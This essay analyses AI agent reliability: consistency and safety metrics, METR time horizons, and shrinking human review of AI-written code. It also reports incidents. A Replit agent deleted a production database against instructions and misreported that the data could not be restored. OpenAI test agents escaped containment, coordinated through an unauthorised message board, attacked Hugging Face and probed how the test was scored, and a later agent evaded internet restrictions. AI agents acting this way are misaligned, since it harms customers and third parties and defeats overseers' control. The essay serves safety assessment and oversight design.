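The fault test was milder than its fault probability of 0.2 suggests. According to the paper's pseudocode, the testing program retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.105) would return a failure to the agent. This may partly explain why most models scored close to 1 on this metric.

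### What the consistency score rewards

The outcome score for a task with success rate p is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds at a task with probability p = 0.9 gets a consistency score of (2p − 1)² = 0.64. The score is 0 at p = 0.5 and 1 at p = 0, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. This makes sense because, if an agent always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks, its operator can send the rest to somebody else. If it instead succeeds 60% of the time on every task, the operator cannot tell which attempts to trust.

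Inconsistency matters more when an agent must repeat a task. If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs and the runs are independent, it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding five times in a row and a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five. A benchmark that credits the best of five attempts would therefore make this agent look almost perfect, but a customer who needs the task done correctly every weekday would see an error in about two weeks out of five.

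Scores based on five runs are also slightly too high on average. If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time, all five runs will succeed 59% of the time, which earns a score of 1, and the average score for the task is about 0.71 instead of 0.64. An early version of the paper scored tasks too low because its formula gave 0 to every task on which the five runs did not all agree. Four readers independently pointed out the mistake.

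### Small gains over two years

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action across runs but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem. Many models still had trouble with reworded instructions, although they handled changed data formats well.

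Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation in customer service was a wrong charge or refund. Newer models were also better calibrated, but this did not reliably help them tell their successes from their failures. On τ-bench, setting aside the least confident answers worked no better than setting aside answers at random for most models, and only modestly better for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. With most of these models, an airline would gain little from abstention, in which doubtful cases are sent to staff.

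A Princeton group's online leaderboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, shows how weakly different qualities of an agent are connected. The most accurate of the 15 agents, at 80.0%, scores 0.54 for discrimination, where 0.5 is chance. The least accurate, at 16.7%, has the fifth-highest score for outcome consistency, presumably because it fails most tasks every time.

The scoring exaggerates the contrast between accuracy and reliability. Accuracy on the leaderboard ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But even the weakest agent scores 0.92 for robustness, so overall reliability has much less room to rise. As a share of the gap between the lowest score and a perfect score, the improvement from lowest to highest is 76% for accuracy and 58% for reliability, so reliability still lags, but by less than in the raw scores.

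### How far the metrics can be trusted

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They used one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and a different one might change the results. Their safety scores depend on a language model's judgement. Where they could, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

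An audit found that agents could reach the answers to the GAIA benchmark in a stored file or on public websites. The researchers blocked these routes before publishing their final results, because otherwise the scores could have reflected agents' ability to find the answers rather than solve the tasks.

The safety score has a more serious weakness for anyone who wants a bound on rare harm. It equals 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity, with weights of 0.25 for low severity and 1 for high. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1 task out of 100 scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4 out of 100. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average because averages hide rare disasters, but the safety score is also an average, so it has the same problem.

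The sample is also too small to estimate how often rare events occur. Five runs of 26 tasks give 130 results. Even with no severe violations, these results would show only that the rate of severe violations is below about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. That upper bound would be higher if repeated runs of the same task tend to fail together.

One objection is that the metrics are redundant, since a model that never fails is automatically consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Two models with the same accuracy can also need very different precautions. This is a good answer for today's agents, but it will get weaker as they improve. An agent that succeeds 999 times in 1,000 scores at least 0.996 for outcome consistency, so the metric would barely distinguish it from a perfect agent. The remaining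 failure might still be a deleted database. To assess that risk, an engineer needs the rate of severe failures, which none of the twelve metrics gives.

### Time horizons

Another common measure of agents is the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a predicted success rate of 80%.

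In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

A long 50% horizon is compatible with a very short horizon at the success rates that dependability requires. METR's original method assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the task's length rises. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon one-fifth as long (an invented ratio). Extending the line gives:

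| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 99% | about 4.6 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 19 seconds |

The last two rows are unreliable because they extend the line far beyond the success rates that METR reports. The line may also have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight line. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. If that holds in general, a company would gain little reliability by giving an agent 3-minute jobs instead of half-hour ones.

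METR has since revised its tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented new evidence on publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Progress was much stronger on work that software can check, which is also the easiest to guard.

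Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on these horizons overstate what agents can do at work. By his account, the length of the internal tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Real work is a better test than a benchmark in that it includes vague instructions and untidy data. But employees give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which could hide some of the progress.

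The newest model that Rabanser and colleagues tested on the twelve metrics dates from May 2026, and Princeton had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8 when it published the final results. Time-horizon measurements cover later models, but they don't fill this gap because they measure whether an agent finishes a task, not what it damages when it fails.

### Should requirements rise with autonomy?

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that act alone than for those whose work a person approves. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system. They attribute the popularity of coding assistants, despite their errors, to the fact that a person approves their work.

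The principle is sensible, but it assumes that the person who approves the work has checked it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company where that became less and less true. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

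The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then its own labels attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The total number had risen 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had risen only 1.5-fold, and review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
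| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were later about 310, so the counts rose more than the percentages. The number that no other person reviewed rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. People commented on more pull requests, about 65 instead of 39, but the number without any human comment rose from 61 to about 245.

He and colleagues found no sign that quality fell suddenly. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These are coarse measures, as the researchers say, and they can miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Suppose that 10% of pull requests contain a defect and that human review catches half of the defects it examines. The fall in human review from 89% to 68% of pull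 requests would then raise the share that contain an undetected defect from 5.6% to 6.6%, which could easily escape notice. But with three times as many pull requests, the number with undetected defects would be about 3.6 times as high.

This is only one company, and it uses AI enthusiastically and sets no limit on spending on coding tools. Evidence from public code is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when contributors were weighted equally, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Among the most automated contributors ("fleet operators" in the paper), the review rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents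 were in use, so agents cannot explain all of the difference.

When people do review AI-written code, the review may take more of their time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for code written by AI. The paper itself found no extra rounds at the company where it was written, but AI-written changes there took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging.

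The company's staff had not formally decided to make their agents autonomous. As the volume grew, they moved review to software and, late in the study, began to approve some changes automatically. By Rabanser and colleagues' principle, the requirements for the agents should have risen at the same time. An organisation can apply this principle only if it tracks the share of work that people actually examine, since the work may still be officially described as approved by a person long after that has stopped being true.

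The severity of an agent's mistakes matters as well as its autonomy. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them irreversible, and makes an irreversible mistake every ten days. If a person reviews only those 10 actions before the agent takes them, and misses one mistake in ten, the rate would fall to one every 100 days. The same person would probably catch fewer mistakes if asked to review all 1,000, because they would have less time for each.

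### The Replit database

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, which sells software development tools, deleted a customer's production database, the live data on which an application depends. The customer, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to make changes. He was supervising the agent as he worked with it, but it could delete the database without his approval, so he learned of the error only after the damage was done.

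Lemkin said the agent had also told him the data could not be restored, which turned out to be wrong. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said such a deletion should never have been possible. The company began to separate the databases that agents use during development from the live ones, and started work on a mode that would let users plan changes without the agent making any.

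The model's error was one of several faults. The agent had permission to delete live data, the only barrier was an instruction in ordinary language, and the customer did not know he could recover the data. Separating the databases removes the hazard however the model behaves, as long as the agent cannot cross from one to the other.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that their metrics could have revealed this vulnerability before release, for example by testing whether the agent still obeyed the instruction when someone reworded it. That is plausible if the agent disobeyed often. But if it deleted a database only once in 1,000 tasks, there would have been an 88% chance of seeing no deletions in 130 runs. Checking what the agent had permission to delete would have taken much less testing.

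### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. OpenAI published its account in August as the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

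A separate METR investigation, published the same month, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored more than to steal the answers.

Suppose an assessor had estimated beforehand that each agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking an outside system. If the agents were independent, about one of the 1,200 would have attacked one, and the chance of 700 doing so would have been practically zero. The message board made the agents' behaviour a common-cause failure, because one agent's discovery could reach all the others. Tests of single agents, such as those in Rabanser and colleagues' study, cannot measure this kind of failure.

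Pan and colleagues analyse the 2026 containment failures in cyber tests as failures at four levels. An agent found a way out of the test environment, continued past the limits of the test, and affected real systems without authorisation, while the people responsible had weak oversight of the environment. They also note that the developers had reduced or disabled ordinary safeguards for these tests. There can be good reasons for this, since testers learn little about the abilities of a model that refuses every request. But the test environment then becomes the main safeguard and requires separate evidence that it works.

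Another developer, Anthropic, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Neither disclosure includes a failure rate. Pan and colleagues advise using such accounts to identify causes but not to calculate rates, because developers seldom publish how many tasks their agents carried out without incident.

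### How the developers responded

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic halted cyber tests by outside organisations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month Reuters reported that the company had also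 shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Pausing limits harm while engineers look for the cause, but does not show that they have found it. The September escape came less than five weeks after OpenAI announced the first pause. Shelving the model is more encouraging from an engineering point of view, because the company based its release decision on a test of the relevant behaviour.

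An assurance case for an agent would have to cover training and testing as well as release, because the attack on Hugging Face and the September escape occurred before any customer was involved. Pan and colleagues propose a written "reliability case" that states the operating conditions, the measurements and the events that make the evidence out of date, such as a new model, tool or document collection. Agents that learn from experience would need further evidence after every change they retain. Pan and colleagues also recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while giving it no more authority than an untrusted program. Permissions and independent checks, which the agent must not be able to waive, then enforce the limits. Like the case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an agent's assurance case would be incomplete without evidence about the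 organisation that runs the tests.

### The five questions for language-model agents

1. **Required failure rate.** Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores before deployment, but do not propose any figures. A useful requirement would limit severe, unauthorised actions per task. If an agent handles 10,000 tasks a month and its owner will tolerate one such action in ten years, the limit is 1 in 1.2 million tasks.
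2. **Evidence.** Showing that rate by testing alone would take about 3.6 million representative tasks without a failure. Benchmarks and time horizons help people to choose between models, but they come nowhere near supporting such a claim. Developers could provide better evidence by publishing their incidents together with the number of tasks or tool calls.
3. **What catches the errors.** Restricted permissions, separate databases and backups give the best protection, because they work whatever the model does. Automated reviewers can examine far more code than people can, but may share the blind spots of the model that wrote it. The evidence supports using agents where mistakes are reversible or where a simple barrier prevents the worst ones. It does not support giving an agent irreversible powers and relying on its instructions to restrain it.
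4. **Whether the person can do the job.** A person can reasonably approve a few consequential actions a day if the agent has to wait for the decision. Reviewing everything becomes impossible as output grows, and the company that He and colleagues studied stopped trying. Someone who merely watches an agent at work may see a deletion only after it has happened.
5. **Whether the organisation learns.** Replit quickly changed its design. OpenAI published a detailed account of the July attack and an outside organisation investigated it, which is more than many industries do after an accident. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, so developers still need monitoring that detects an escape before its victims do.
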